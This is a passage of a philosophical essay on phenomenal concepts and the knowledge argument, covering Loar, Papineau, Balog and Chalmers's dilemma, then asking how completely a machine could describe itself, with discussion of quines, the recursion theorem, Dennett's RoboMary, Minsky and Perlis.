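To avoid this, materialists need phenomenal concepts that refer to a state without going through some further property of it. Brian Loar suggested in 1990 that they are a special kind of recognitional concept. *Introduction to Consciousness and Content*, which opens a book of Loar's essays, illustrates the ordinary kind with Jerry, who sees a platypus for the first time in a zoo. He forms a concept of that kind of animal and can then recognise other platypuses, even if he knows nothing else about them. He recognises them by how they look, and they could have looked different. Loar thinks a person who recognises an itch doesn't rely on a further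 property in this way, but applies her concept directly to the state as it occurs.

On this account, Mary already knew about the brain state that red things cause, but she could not recognise it by being in it. Seeing red gives her a second concept of the state, which lets her think new thoughts, such as that other people are in this state when they look at tomatoes. Such thoughts can be true or false, which gives this account an advantage over the ability reply. Loar can also explain why zombies are conceivable. We don't think of neurons when we recognise a feeling, so our concept of the feeling does not rule out the neurons firing without it.

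### "This state"

John Perry, Jenann Ismael and others compare phenomenal concepts to indexicals, words such as "I" and "now" whose reference depends on who uses them and when. A person could know every objective fact about the history of the world and still not know what time it is, yet nobody concludes from this that the present moment is non-physical. Similarly, Mary might have known all about a certain brain state and learned on her release only that "I am in this state now". We could not deduce her new thought from physics, and could suppose it false without contradicting physics, because an objective description of the world does not contain the word "this".

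Chalmers argues that Mary learns more than this. A lost hiker's ignorance of where they are depends on their point of view, and another person who knew all the objective facts couldn't share it. But anyone who had never seen red could know all the physical facts and still not know what Mary's experience is like, whatever their point of view. Mary can also learn that this state is such-and-such, where "such-and-such" expresses her new concept. She would learn nothing from that if the concept just meant "this state".

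Papineau gives another reason to doubt the comparison in *Phenomenal and Perceptual Concepts*, where he abandons the view he held in *Thinking about Consciousness* (2002) that phenomenal concepts are partly indexical. He considers someone who sees an unfamiliar bird in the garden, remembers it later and wonders whether it was a migrant. We say "that bird" in such cases only because we have no name for it. The concept refers to the same bird each time, which lets us collect information about it. An indexical would be useless for this because it could refer to a different bird tomorrow, and what we learned about today's bird might not be true of that one.

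### Thoughts that contain an experience

Papineau's 2002 book also compared phenomenal concepts to quotation. When we mention a word by quoting it, the word itself appears in the sentence. He proposed that we think of an experience in the form "the experience: —", and fill the blank with the experience itself or an imagined re-creation of it. In her room, Mary could not have such a concept of seeing red because she had nothing to put in the blank.

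*In Defense of the Phenomenal Concept Strategy* (Balog, 2012) develops a similar account. A thought about water can be made up of any neurons, as long as it has the right causal connections to water. But when someone in pain thinks about the pain in terms of how it feels, the pain is part of the thought, which is why the thought refers to it. Balog holds that thoughts about past pains or other people's pains depend on thoughts that contain a pain.

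Balog uses this to explain why zombies are conceivable. The concept of pain refers to whatever pain it contains rather than whatever fits some description, so no description of neurons contradicts the thought that pain is absent. She also uses it to explain the explanatory gap. Once we know how H2O behaves, it makes no sense to suppose that water is some other substance that merely accompanies H2O. But we can sensibly suppose that pain merely accompanies a brain state, because we grasp pain through what it is like to have it, without any information about causes. More information about causes will therefore never seem to explain pain.

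Levine doubts that an experience's physical presence in a thought can explain how the thinker is aware of it. A thought might contain a neural state without giving the thinker any knowledge of that state, just as a book can contain glue without its readers learning anything about glue. Balog answers that the contained state is felt, so there is something it is like to have the thought. That is plausible, but then the feeling explains the knowledge, and her account needs more than containment.

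The quotational model also has a problem with thoughts about absent experiences. A week after leaving the room, Mary can think "I am not now having that experience, or imagining it", and she may well be right. If her concept always contained the experience or a re-creation of it, having the thought would make it false.

Papineau therefore replaces quotation with stored patterns, which he calls sensory templates. When someone sees a bird, her visual system stores a template that later sightings or acts of imagination can reactivate, and she attaches information to it. The kind of information determines what the template refers to. If she attaches the fact that the bird is missing a claw, the template refers to that particular bird, and if she attaches a taste for seeds, it refers to the species. But if she expects what she sees to disappear when she closes her eyes, or go fuzzy when she is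 tired, she is using the template to think about her experience of seeing the bird.

Mary has no template for red because human beings acquire templates from stimulation, which Papineau regards as an accident of our biology. Someone born with the template could imagine red, and so think of the experience by how it feels, without leaving the room. Once Mary has the template, she can copy its information into a file that involves no sensation. This explains how she can think about red a week later, when she is neither seeing nor imagining it.

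On his account, a phenomenal concept refers to an experience because of the job it does in storing information. He accepts the surprising consequence that a state that felt like nothing could do the same job. This makes the concept easy to explain in physical terms, but it also means that a zombie could have the same kind of concept. Chalmers builds his main objection to the strategy on such cases.

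### The revelation thesis

Each of these models assumes that a person can think of her experience by how it feels and still be ignorant of what it is. The revelation thesis denies this. It holds that having an experience, and attending to it, puts a person in a position to know its nature. David Lewis, himself a materialist, argued in 1995 that a claim of this kind is part of our ordinary notion of qualia, and that materialists have to reject it. It is easy to see why:

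1. Anyone who attends to her own pain can know the whole nature of pain from that alone.
2. If pain is a brain state, then being that brain state is part of its nature.
3. Nobody can find out that pain is a brain state just by attending to it.
4. Therefore pain is not a brain state.

The argument is valid and hardly anyone disputes the third premise, so materialists have to reject the first. Discovering more about opacity or self-models would not help them, because according to the first premise nothing about pain is hidden.

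Kripke's point that whatever feels like pain is pain offers some support for the thesis that introspection shows what experience is, but less than it seems to. If feeling a certain way is enough to make a state pain, we may be unable to mistake other states for pain, but we may still not know what feeling that way consists in. Similarly, a person may always be able to tell when a bell is ringing without knowing anything about vibrations.

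Philip Goff calls a concept transparent if it reveals the nature of what it refers to, and opaque if it reveals nothing significant about that nature. He argues that physicalists have to treat our concept of pain as opaque. On that view, a man in agony would know nothing about what it is to be in agony, however closely he attended to it. Goff finds this incredible, and it is hard to accept that we are as ignorant of the nature of pain as someone who knows it only by the description "the thing in the box".

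Papineau sets out, then replies to, another argument for the thesis, based on the stability of our concepts. What "water" refers to depends on what is in the lakes, but no discovery could have shown that "pain", used for how pain feels, referred to something else. Opponents of materialism explain the difference by saying we already know what pain essentially is. If we do, we should be able to tell by reasoning whether pain is a certain kind of neural activity. Since we can't, they conclude that pain is not neural activity of that kind.

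Papineau replies that the concept is stable because we use the experience to refer to it, not because we know its essence. The comparison with quotation is helpful even though he has given up the quotational model. A quoted word could not have turned out to be another word, yet a person can quote a word without knowing what it means. This is a good reply to the argument from stability, but it does not answer Goff, because quoting an unfamiliar word seems to give us much less than having a pain does.

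Balog tries to accommodate both sides by distinguishing two senses in which introspection might reveal the nature of pain. Introspection does not analyse pain into physical or functional parts, so it does not reveal what a physicalist takes its nature to be. But the pain itself is present in the thought, and having it shows the person what it is like, which is something essential to it. On her account, the man in agony knows an essential fact about his state without knowing that a neuroscientist could state the same fact in other words.

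The strong form of the revelation thesis, that introspection shows us the whole nature of an experience, is hard to defend. When Dennett's guitar player learned to hear the harmonic in an open string, the first attempt to attend to the sound seemed to have missed something. A defender can answer that training changed the experience, and that introspection fully revealed each experience while it lasted. But this defense makes the thesis almost impossible to test. We also cannot use introspection to confirm that it leaves nothing out, because the check would miss whatever introspection misses.

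It is more plausible that having a pain shows us only part of its nature. Even this may cause trouble for materialists, since they would have to find that part in the complete physical description. They can reply, as Balog does, that the description includes it but we don't recognise it there. The dispute then depends on whether someone who knows a thing's nature in one way must be able, on reflection, to recognise it when it is described in another way.

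William Molyneux asked John Locke whether a man born blind, who knew cubes by touch, would recognise one if he gained his sight. He might not at first, even though he had learned something by touch about what a cube is. But he could probably work it out, because a cube has eight corners whether he feels them or sees them. Nobody has found a similar shared feature that would let us reason from neurons to pain. The residue view says this is because neurons and pain have no such nature in common. A type-B materialist has to say that our concept of pain represents no such feature, so we have nothing to match with what we know about neurons.

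### Chalmers's dilemma

Chalmers argues that no account of phenomenal concepts can give materialists what they want from it. They propose that our concepts have some special feature, such as containing the experiences they refer to. Let C be the claim that human beings have this feature, and let P again be the complete physical truth. C has to explain our epistemic situation, by which he means which of our beliefs about experience are true, which are justified and which amount to substantial knowledge. Physics also has to explain C, or the materialist will have replaced one unexplained fact with another. He argues that C can't meet both conditions:

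1. If P & ~C is conceivable, physics does not explain C.
2. If P & ~C is not conceivable, the zombies we conceive of satisfy C.
3. These zombies do not share our epistemic situation.
4. If the zombies satisfy C but do not share our epistemic situation, C does not explain our epistemic situation.
5. Therefore either physics does not explain C, or C does not explain our epistemic situation.

The argument assumes that we can conceive of zombies, which type-B materialists accept, but not that zombies are possible. It also assumes that a good physical explanation shows clearly why the thing explained must be so. A materialist could reject that standard, but would then have little reason to worry about the original gap between brain and experience.

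Chalmers's argument depends mostly on the claim that zombies do not share our epistemic situation. To support it, he imagines two zombie philosophers. One insists that they are conscious in a sense that goes beyond any function, and the other denies it. In our world, he says, a type-B materialist and a dualist would both side with the first philosopher, but in a zombie world the second seems to be right. He also imagines Zombie Mary, who leaves her black-and-white room and sees a tomato. She gains the ability to sort red things and perhaps the knowledge that she is in this state now, but she does not seem to learn what seeing red is like, because it isn't like anything for her.

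The same problem appears from an engineer's point of view. Suppose an engineer builds a system with quotational concepts by placing a neural state N inside a more complex state that refers to it. If someone replaced N with a silicon state M that had the same effects, we would not expect the system's knowledge to change, so it apparently knew nothing about what N was like in itself. If we suppose instead that the quoted state is a felt quality, replacing it with a different quality would change what the system knows, but then we have assumed what we wanted to explain.

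Chalmers calls accounts like the engineer's thin, and accounts that build in experience or some special way of knowing it thick. He classes the indexical model and Papineau's quotational model as thin. Loar's account is thick because he assumes that a state can present itself to a person without any contingent appearance in between, and doesn't explain how a neural state could do this.

### The replies

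*The Phenomenal Concept Strategy* (Carruthers and Veillet, 2007) defends a version of the reply that zombies do share our epistemic situation. When a zombie says "I am conscious", it is talking about whatever states play the part in its life that phenomenal states play in ours. It does have these "schmenomenal" states, so its beliefs can be as true and as well justified as ours, even though they are about something else. Physics could then explain the special feature of our concepts, and that feature could explain our epistemic situation, since zombies share both with us.

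Chalmers had considered this reply and objected that it changes the thought experiment. When we conceive of a zombie, we conceive of a being with no inner life, not one with a different but equally rich inner life, so it has nothing comparable to know about. Carruthers and Veillet can reply that this begs the question, because on a causal theory of reference the zombie's words must refer to something. But Chalmers needs only one conceivable zombie whose beliefs about consciousness are false or empty, and a physicalist who has already granted that zombies are conceivable would find it hard to deny him that.

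In 1999 Balog imagined conscious people, whom she called Yogis, who can directly recognise some of their own brain states even though these states feel like nothing. If Yogis could do this, perhaps zombies could also recognise their own brain states directly. Chalmers thinks the comparison fails. Once a Yogi found out which brain state triggered an act of recognition, no question would remain about what the Yogi was recognising. But when we find out which brain state triggers our judgments about red, we still want to know about how red looks to us.

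Murillo-Lara objects to a different part of the argument. Zombies lack a kind of mental state that we have, so if a being must have all our psychological attributes to share our epistemic situation, zombies are unsuitable for testing whether C explains that situation. This objection would block one half of the dilemma, but it makes experience part of what puts us in our epistemic situation, and a materialist will again have to explain how physics accounts for experience.

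Balog now accepts both results. If we describe the special feature in phenomenal terms, by saying that our thoughts contain felt experiences, we can explain our knowledge of experience but can't see how the feature follows from physics. Described in neural terms, the feature follows from physics but doesn't make our knowledge intelligible. Balog says that both descriptions may refer to the same fact. The new gap would then be the original one again, since it too comes from using phenomenal concepts on one side and physical concepts on the other.

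Chalmers had called this kind of explanation circular because it uses phenomenal concepts to explain why a gap does not matter, and then has to assume that the gap between physics and those concepts does not matter either. Balog replies that Chalmers's argument is also circular, because it assumes that such gaps count against physicalism, which is the assumption in dispute. She concludes that each side can defend itself by starting from its own assumption, but neither can refute the other without begging the question.

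Chalmers and Balog disagree less than they appear to. Chalmers says his dilemma shows only that the phenomenal concept strategy gives type-B materialism no support, not that type-B materialism is false. Balog claims that the strategy makes physicalism a viable option. A physicalist can consistently say everything she says, so she seems right that the dilemma does not refute physicalism. But someone who doubts that a physical system could know what red is like has no reason to be persuaded by an account that has to mention felt experience to explain that knowledge. On that narrower point, Chalmers has the stronger argument.

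Some materialists may prefer to go further and deny that experiences are present to us in any special way. According to Balog, Levin advises physicalists to do this because the idea is supported only by intuitions they have already explained away. Denying it makes phenomenal concepts much easier to explain. It also brings the materialist closer to type-A materialism, since it leaves less for Mary to learn.

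Papineau (2019), in *Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'*, separates the failure to deduce facts about experience from the puzzlement people feel. Many other facts also seem to resist deduction from physics, and philosophers can't agree whether experience is a special case, so he thinks ordinary people are unlikely to be puzzled because they have noticed something special about experience. He again attributes their puzzlement to an intuitive belief that mind and brain are distinct. They ask how the brain "gives rise to" consciousness, as fire gives rise to smoke, but nobody says that H2O gives rise to water, because the two are the same thing.

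If Papineau is right, the phenomenal concept strategy can at most answer the philosophical arguments against materialism. A type-B materialist who also wants to explain the problem intuitions will need something like the mechanisms that Schwarz, Pereboom and Graziano propose to explain why people believe in the distinction.

Balog doubts that further evidence about the brain could settle the dispute, because both sides can accommodate the same findings. She thinks we have to compare the two views of the world as wholes. Physicalists can point out that if experience is not physical, either it has no effects on what we do, or our actions have two sufficient causes, or physics has gaps. Chalmers can point out that his account of possibility does not have to treat pain as an exception.

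## How completely a machine can describe itself, and what that would tell it

The most direct test of the knowledge-gap view would be to give someone complete knowledge of her own workings and see whether the experience of red still puzzled her. Nobody can do this with a person, but a computer could come much closer. It can read its own program, and its state at any moment is a string of numbers in its memory. How much of itself could it describe, and would whatever it left out have anything to do with qualia?

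### A program that holds its own text

At first it seems that no program could contain a complete description of itself, because the description would have to contain a description of the description, and so on without end. Programmers avoid this regress by using one piece of text in two ways. The trick also works in English:

> Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

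Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the whole of it, including the quotation. The same words appear twice, once as the instruction and once, in quotation marks, as the text it applies to. Programs that print their own code, called quines after the philosopher W. V. Quine, work the same way.

A quine only prints itself, but in 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved a much more general result, the recursion theorem. Take any program G that needs two inputs, the text of a program and some data y. G might search the text for errors, for instance, or simulate what the program would do with y. According to the theorem, there is a program e that does to its own text whatever G does to the text it receives:

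e(y) = G(e, y)

The proof uses the same trick as the quine:

1. If x is the text of a program with two inputs, let s(x) be the text of a program that takes one input, y, and runs x on x itself and y. Then s(x), run on y, gives x(x, y).
2. Let n be the text of a program that takes x and y, writes out s(x), and runs G on s(x) and y. Then n(x, y) = G(s(x), y).
3. Let e be s(n). Then e(y) = n(n, y) = G(s(n), y) = G(e, y).

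The artificial intelligence pioneer Marvin Minsky argues in *Matter, Mind and Models* (1965) that a machine can hold a complete description of itself and still have capacity left for other work. It can also run the description to calculate what it would do in a hypothetical situation. It can't analyse each of its steps as it takes them, because the analysis takes steps too, and the machine would never get past the first one. But with enough memory it could record one of its states and examine every detail of the recording later.

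A machine's description of its own program can therefore be complete. If qualia are gaps in a machine's self-description, they must be in its predictions about itself or its record of its current state.

### What the machine cannot predict or record

A machine that has its own program text may still be unable to work out everything it will do. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a program H existed, we could write a program D that runs H on D's own text and then does the opposite of what H predicts, running forever if H predicts that D will stop and stopping otherwise. H would be wrong about D, so H cannot exist. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of such theorems, includes Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result. If a property concerns what programs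 compute, and some programs have it while others lack it, no general procedure can determine for every program whether it has that property.

These theorems rule out a single method that works for every program, but they don't make any particular program mysterious. A computer with 10 bits of memory has only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states. If it receives no new input and is still running after 1,024 steps, it must have been in some state twice, so it will repeat itself for ever. A larger computer could therefore work out what the small one will do. A camera's software sorts a colour in a limited number of steps, so a robot could work through all of them.

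A machine that describes itself in only part of its memory can't have a different description for each of its possible states. A system of n bits has 2ⁿ possible states, while a model of m bits can contain only 2ᵐ different descriptions, so if m is smaller than n, some states must share a description. Suppose our 10-bit computer sets aside 7 bits for describing its whole memory. It then has 128 descriptions for 1,024 states, an average of eight states per description. In a robot with 64 billion bits of memory, 8 billion of which held the self-description, each description would cover an average of 2 to the power of 56 billion states. Enlarging the description wouldn't remove the limit, because the description must fit inside the robot and leave room for something to read it.

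But this doesn't make any particular part of the machine impossible to copy. The small computer can copy any seven of its ten bits into its model and copy the other three later, but the model can't hold all ten at once. If three of the bits always match three of the others, seven bits are enough to distinguish every state that occurs. The colour in front of the camera takes 24 bits to specify, and a robot with billions of bits could easily keep a full copy of it, along with the sensor readings that produced it.

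Our own memories are much more limited. In *Self-Examination*, a section of *The Society of Mind*, Minsky suggests that the systems controlling our memory have too little temporary storage to represent their own activities in much detail. He adds that reflecting on a mental state changes it, so trying to know our present state is like photographing something that moves too fast. He also doubts that a mind has any single present state to know, because signals take time to pass between its parts. All this could explain why we find it hard to report a train of thought. It is less helpful with standard examples of qualia such as the experience of a red wall or a dull ache, which can stay much the same for minutes while we attend to it.

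### Why such limits do not explain qualia

The limits on self-description also apply to states that nobody finds puzzling. A laptop can't store a full record of its memory in a small part of that memory, but no one concludes from this that its data has an ineffable quality. In people, the same limits would cover beliefs as well as the look of red. An explanation of qualia that relied only on these limits would therefore fail the belief test. It would also fail the step test, because information doesn't seem non-physical merely because it is missing.

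Brcic and Yampolskiy try to connect a limit of this kind with consciousness. They offer what they call a proof sketch of a theorem of "limited self-awareness", according to which every agent has some internal processes that it is unaware of. An agent is aware of a process, in their sense, if it observes the process and has a model that predicts it. They assume that the agent has limited computing resources, that every process uses up at least some minimum amount of them, and that awareness of a process can lag only a limited time behind it. The proof then goes roughly as follows:

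1. No process can be aware of itself. If it were, its awareness would be part of the process, so it would have to be aware of that awareness too, and so on for ever, which would take infinite resources.
2. Draw an arrow from each process that is aware of another to the one it is aware of. If no arrow points to some process, the agent is unaware of that process.
3. If an arrow points to every process, take a group of processes that the arrows connect. The group as a whole is a larger process, and by step 1 it can't be aware of itself.
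4. Either way, the agent is unaware of some process.

The regress in the first step depends on assuming that being aware of a process means being aware of every part of it. Brcic and Yampolskiy don't assume this elsewhere, since they say the model should be simpler than the process. A simpler model can leave out its own activity. Minsky had noted that a machine's model of itself could be greatly simplified, and that the model inside that model could be empty, so the regress would stop almost at once.

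The third step is also doubtful. If two processes monitor each other, both are monitored, but in the argument the pair counts as a further process that nothing monitors. No stated assumption makes every connected group a process, and it is unclear what the agent would miss apart from how the two work together. Brcic and Yampolskiy leave open whether such loops can occur. If they can't, the theorem is true simply because a finite chain of monitors must end with one that nothing monitors.

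This more modest result is plausible, but it leaves open which process escapes attention, and that could be one that clears unused memory. Brcic and Yampolskiy also suggest that consciousness is a feeling that comes from the processes of self-awareness, because we receive their results without being aware of the processes themselves. Their theorem doesn't support this, because it would apply equally to an agent that monitored itself and felt nothing.

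### Knowing the code, reading the state and entering the state

A robot that has the full text of its vision software can still lack some knowledge of its own colour vision. The text specifies everything about how the robot would respond to each colour, but not which colour is in front of it now. To find that out, the robot has to read the register where the software stores the current colour. If its camera had never pointed at anything red, the robot could have read both the text and the register without ever being in the state that red things cause. To enter that state, it would have to look at something red or write the number for red into the register.

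These kinds of access come apart in people too:

| | Knows how colour vision works | Can read a colour state in physical terms | Can enter the state of seeing red |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sighted child | No | No | Yes, by looking |
| Mary in her room, with a scanner | Yes | Yes, in other people's brains | No |
| A robot that can write to its own colour registers | Yes | Yes, in itself | Yes, with or without a red object |

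"Complete self-knowledge" can mean just knowing the code and reading the state, which is the sort of knowledge Mary already has about other people. If it also includes being able to enter the state, the system has something Mary lacks, but this may not be a further piece of information, and a defender of the ability reply would say that it isn't.

### RoboMary

In *Sweet Dreams*, Dennett argues that a robot could start with knowledge of its code and end up knowing what it is like to see red. His example, RoboMary, is a standard Mark 19 robot with black-and-white cameras, though the rest of her hardware can handle colour. While she waits for colour cameras, she learns everything about the colour vision of Mark 19s, including the code numbers they use for a million shades. She then writes software that adds colour to her camera images. When she looks at a ripe banana, the software finds the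 usual numbers for ripe bananas and inserts them in the right pixels. She compares the numbers in her registers with those in other Mark 19s looking at the same things, and corrects any errors. When her colour cameras are installed and she switches off the software, she notices no difference.

Dennett anticipates the objection that RoboMary has cheated by giving herself the experience of yellow instead of deducing what it would be like, much as a surgeon might produce colour experiences in the human Mary by stimulating her brain. His first answer is that Mary may use her imagination however she likes, and that RoboMary is doing the same, since she has added no hardware.

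Dennett then removes the disputed step in a version he calls Locked RoboMary. Unbreakable software restricts her colour registers to shades of grey, so she can neither see nor imagine red. She uses spare memory to build a model of herself, which she studies from the outside as she might study another robot. She looks at a tomato, which appears grey to her, and records in great detail how she reacts. He calls this total reaction state A. Her model is not locked, so it goes into state B, the reaction she would have had to seeing red. She works out all the differences between A and B and adjusts herself until she is in state B.

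Dennett describes state B as what an experience of red would normally leave behind, with all the expectations and dispositions that go with it. He insists that it is neither an experience of red nor an act of imagining red. He concludes that RoboMary now knows what it is like to see a red tomato, and that nothing will surprise her when someone unlocks her colour system.

Just before she adjusts herself, she has a complete description of state B but isn't in it. If she already knows what red is like, she doesn't need to adjust herself. If she doesn't know, then a complete physical description was not enough, and she learns something by changing her state. Jackson had made a similar point about whether the human Mary would need to imagine red.

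Dennett could reply that anyone who draws a conclusion changes the state of her brain, so perhaps RoboMary's adjustment is just what drawing this conclusion consists in. But when a student follows a proof, she comes to believe the conclusion because she understands the premises. RoboMary could make the same adjustments by following a list of instructions, without knowing that they had anything to do with colour. In Dennett's own example of Swamp Mary, a bolt of lightning happens to put her brain into the condition that seeing a red rose would have produced. If she then knows what red is like, nobody would say that she deduced it. RoboMary, unlike Swamp Mary, understands which state to enter and why, but her knowledge of what seeing colour is like still seems to come from entering that state.

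The lock may also fail to keep the experience of red out of the process by which RoboMary finds her answer. Dennett says that her model readily goes into the state of a normal Mark 19 seeing a red tomato. According to functionalism, anything in the right functional state has the experience. So if the model is complete, an experience of red may well occur in the spare memory while she calculates, even though the lock keeps it out of her own colour system.

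Despite these objections, Dennett's story, if it is coherent, still shows that nobody has to see red in order to end up like someone who has seen it, and that the physical facts contain all the information needed to get there. It does not show that anyone can deduce what red looks like. The result fits Papineau's suggestion that only an accident of our biology makes us need stimulation before we can think about a colour by how it looks. It also fits the view that Mary gains an ability or a concept and not a new fact.

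Some readers will object more simply that robots have no qualia. Dennett replies that this assumes materialism is false, since his kind of materialism implies that we are robots too, made of smaller robots. He is right that his opponents can't assume that RoboMary lacks experience, but her lack of surprise isn't enough to show that she knows what red is like, because a robot without experience might also report no surprise. Beaton (2005), in *What RoboDennett still doesn't know*, argues that the dispute depends on whether Dennett is right that there is no fact of the matter about what subjective experience consists in, and that Dennett's mistake is not a simple equivocation on the word "knows".

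### Two robots with the same eyes

The RoboMary thought experiment is about what a robot could find out about a colour it has never seen. We can also ask whether full access to its own workings would change a robot's attitude to the colours it sees every day. To explore this, we can compare two imaginary robots that see, reason and talk equally well. The opaque robot has only tokens for colours and the distances between them, like the camera's reporting module. The transparent robot has the same tokens, but whenever one occurs, it can also retrieve the sensor readings, the 24-bit number and each step by which its software chose the token.

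We can ask whether either robot would be puzzled without deciding whether it is conscious. Chalmers describes judgments he calls quasi-phenomenal, which have the same form as our puzzled judgments about experience but do not have to be about consciousness. For example, a robot, or even a zombie, might judge that it has some special property that it knows about in a first-person way and that physics can't easily explain.

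Like the camera's module, the opaque robot would find its red simple and hard to describe, and it might wonder whether another robot's red was its own green. The transparent robot would have much less reason for any of this. It can list the steps that produced its red and send the list to another robot of the same design, which could then set its own registers to match. If an engineer had swapped the two robots' tokens for red and green, the robots could discover the swap by comparing their records. Redness would be neither simple nor ineffable, at least within their shared design.

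It is harder to say whether the transparent robot would still feel that physics leaves something out. The explanations of our own puzzlement give different predictions:

| Explanation of our puzzlement | Would the transparent robot be puzzled? |
|---|---|
| We do not perceive the mechanism, and conclude that there isn't one (Armstrong) | No |
| Introspection gives each sensation a simple quality that it doesn't have (Pereboom) | Only if introspection still does so when the details are available |
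| Perception makes us certain of tags that the physical facts don't settle (Schwarz) | Partly |
| We have two unconnected concepts of the same state (Loar, Balog and Papineau) | Yes, unless its designers connect the two concepts |

If Schwarz is right, the transparent robot could become almost certain which tag goes with which physical state, so no colour would surprise it the way red surprised Mary. But the tags would not follow from any physical description, so the robot might still find zombies conceivable while being almost certain that none exist.

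On Pereboom's explanation, an illusion might persist alongside correct information. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even after we have measured them. A robot might likewise read the full list of sensor values and still represent its red as a simple quality. This would depend on whether the details changed the introspective representation or merely appeared beside it. A woman who watched her own neurons on a screen would have only the second kind of detail. She would have two sources of information about her experience, much as neuroscientists already do when they see red, and some neuroscientists still seem puzzled.

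If a machine has access to its own workings, we also need to know which of its processes receive the information and how its concepts use it. A robot that consulted its records only when someone asked for them might otherwise talk about the colours it sees much as we do.

### Would intelligent machines share the puzzle?

Minsky predicted in 1965 that intelligent machines would be as confused as people about mind and matter, and as stubborn in their convictions. He starts by defining a model of an object, for a particular observer, as anything that observer can use to answer questions about the object. A man can use his model of himself to say how tall he is, but to say what kind of thing he is, he has to describe that model, which requires a model of the model.

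Minsky thinks our models of the world fall roughly into two parts, one for mechanical and geometrical matters and the other for goals, meanings and social life. Our models of ourselves are divided the same way. When someone asks a man about his own nature, he notices the division and reports that he has a mind as well as a body. He becomes confused as soon as he tries to say more, because the boundary between the parts is indistinct and their connections are complicated.

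On this account, people would keep separate models of objects and minds even if science unified the two. Chemists kept their own concepts after quantum mechanics because they can't do their everyday work with the basic concepts of quantum theory. Facts about neurons would be just as unhelpful for explaining why a friend is angry. A transparent robot that had to plan its work and deal with other agents might also need both models, and might describe itself in dualist terms even though it could read its own code.

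Minsky's explanation accounts well for a general belief in minds and bodies, but much less well for why red is puzzling. On his account, beliefs and goals should puzzle us at least as much as colours do, because they fall on the mental side of his division. He also conjectures that consciousness is closely related to how far a machine looks up and interprets its instructions as it runs. A beginner at the piano applies the rules of notation to every note, while an experienced player no longer has to. The conjecture fits the attention we give to new skills, but colours are among the most vivid things in our experience, and we never consult rules to see red.

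Minsky's account of free will may be more useful here. According to Minsky, we dislike the thought that laws or chance control our actions, so we add a third part to our model of ourselves, a will or spirit. Whenever we discover a regularity in our behaviour, we move it into the part of the model that follows rules, so the part for the will is always empty and nobody can say anything meaningful about it. Perhaps we treat qualia similarly, assigning every feature of red we can explain to the mechanism and keeping the word "quale" for the rest. This would explain why each new discovery seems to leave the quale unexplained. But Minsky traces the will to a childhood resentment of compulsion, and it is not obvious what would motivate us to do the same with colours.

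In 1987, Chalmers made a prediction similar to Minsky's, that almost any intelligent machine would say it was conscious and be puzzled about its consciousness. He drew a much stronger conclusion, that any convincing theory of consciousness must allow that machines can be conscious. By 2018 he denied that self-models inevitably produce problem intuitions, which shows how much the prediction depends on details of design. He also says that a full solution to the meta-problem would have to explain why some people lack these intuitions, if some do. A good theory might therefore predict that machines of the same design could disagree about the hard problem, depending on what they had learned and how they reasoned about it.

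A short contribution to an online discussion in July 2010, *Is self-ignorance a prerequisite of human-like sentience?*, argues almost the opposite of Minsky. If we perceived ourselves with complete accuracy, it suggests, each thought would come with an awareness of the pattern of neurons behind it and of how that pattern led to the next. We would experience ourselves as mechanical and no longer attribute our thoughts to a single "I". It tentatively concludes that a machine able to perceive and alter its own program could not have human-like sentience, though it might be sentient in some very different way. We might not recognise that sentience, because we would see the mechanism behind everything the machine said and decide that it was only following rules. We would then keep trying to make the machine sentient when it already was.

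The argument is persuasive about the belief that one has a mystical will. Minsky observes that nobody who thoroughly understands a machine feels any urge to attribute a will to it, and a transparent robot might well take the same view of itself. But holding that belief is different from being in pain. A doctor who knows a lot about the nerves in her back may have fewer strange beliefs about her backache, but it can hurt as much as anyone else's. To show that sentience requires ignorance, one would have to show that feeling pain depends on false or incomplete beliefs about it.

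The self-ignorance hypothesis also relies on a kind of self-perception that no finite mind could have. A brain that tried to represent every one of its own firings as it happened would face the regress that Minsky describes. Any real machine has to choose which of its processes to examine and rely on simplified models of the rest. Ordinary intelligent machines might well be confused about themselves as a result, so in most cases Minsky's prediction and the hypothesis need not conflict. The two views differ about a machine that could inspect any process it chose and used what it found in its everyday models of itself.

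### Would a perfect description still be only a description?

A defender of the residue view can allow machines as much self-knowledge as logic permits. Suppose the transparent robot prints its program, a record of its present state and an account of how each state leads to the next. All of this describes structure and dynamics. If the argument from structure and dynamics is sound, nobody, including the robot, can deduce from the printout whether there is anything it is like to be the robot. If the robot knows that it has experiences, it must know this from something other than the printout.

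On this view, the robot's attitude to the hard problem is poor evidence about the problem itself. A robot that felt no puzzlement might have no experiences, or might have them but lack the concepts to think about them. If it did feel puzzled, it might have noticed something real, or it might have a misleading model of itself. A defender of the residue view can accept any of these results, so none of them would refute the view or support it very strongly.

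Suppose engineers built many pairs of robots that differed only in their access to their own workings. If only the robots with less access complained of an explanatory gap, this would be good evidence that limited access can produce such complaints without qualia playing any part. It would also make it more plausible that limited access produces the same complaints in people. The experiment would have to exclude robots that had learned their complaints from people, since they might only be repeating what they had learned.

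In *Consciousness as Self-Function* (1997), the computer scientist Donald Perlis challenges the residue view's assumption that a functional description must leave experience out. He argues that we don't yet see how experience could be a function, but that this is no evidence that it isn't one. He compares experience with the apparent purposes of living things. A wasp's nest-building once seemed to involve something beyond any mechanism, until evolutionary theory, biochemistry and the theory of computation made it intelligible as a mechanical process. Chalmers argues that the puzzles about life were always puzzles about functions, but Perlis replies that they did not look that way at the time.

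Perlis himself proposes that consciousness is a special form of self-reference, by which a system distinguishes itself from the rest of the world. He argues for this by imagining an experience that loses its qualities one by one. Someone looking at a red apple could lose the redness and see a grey apple, then lose the brightness and shape and merely know that an apple is in front of her. Finally, she could lose that knowledge too. Perlis suggests that a bare awareness might remain, which he calls the ur-quale, and that it might be a process that takes note of itself. He also points out that a pain has to be someone's pain, so nothing can be in pain unless it is, in some sense, a self.

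Such a self would be useful for correcting mistakes, because a system has to distinguish the world from its own beliefs about the world to do so. For example, if it mistakes a wolf for a dog, it can change its belief but not the animal. Perlis thinks that noticing this difference, and recognising an error as one's own, requires a particularly strong kind of self-model.

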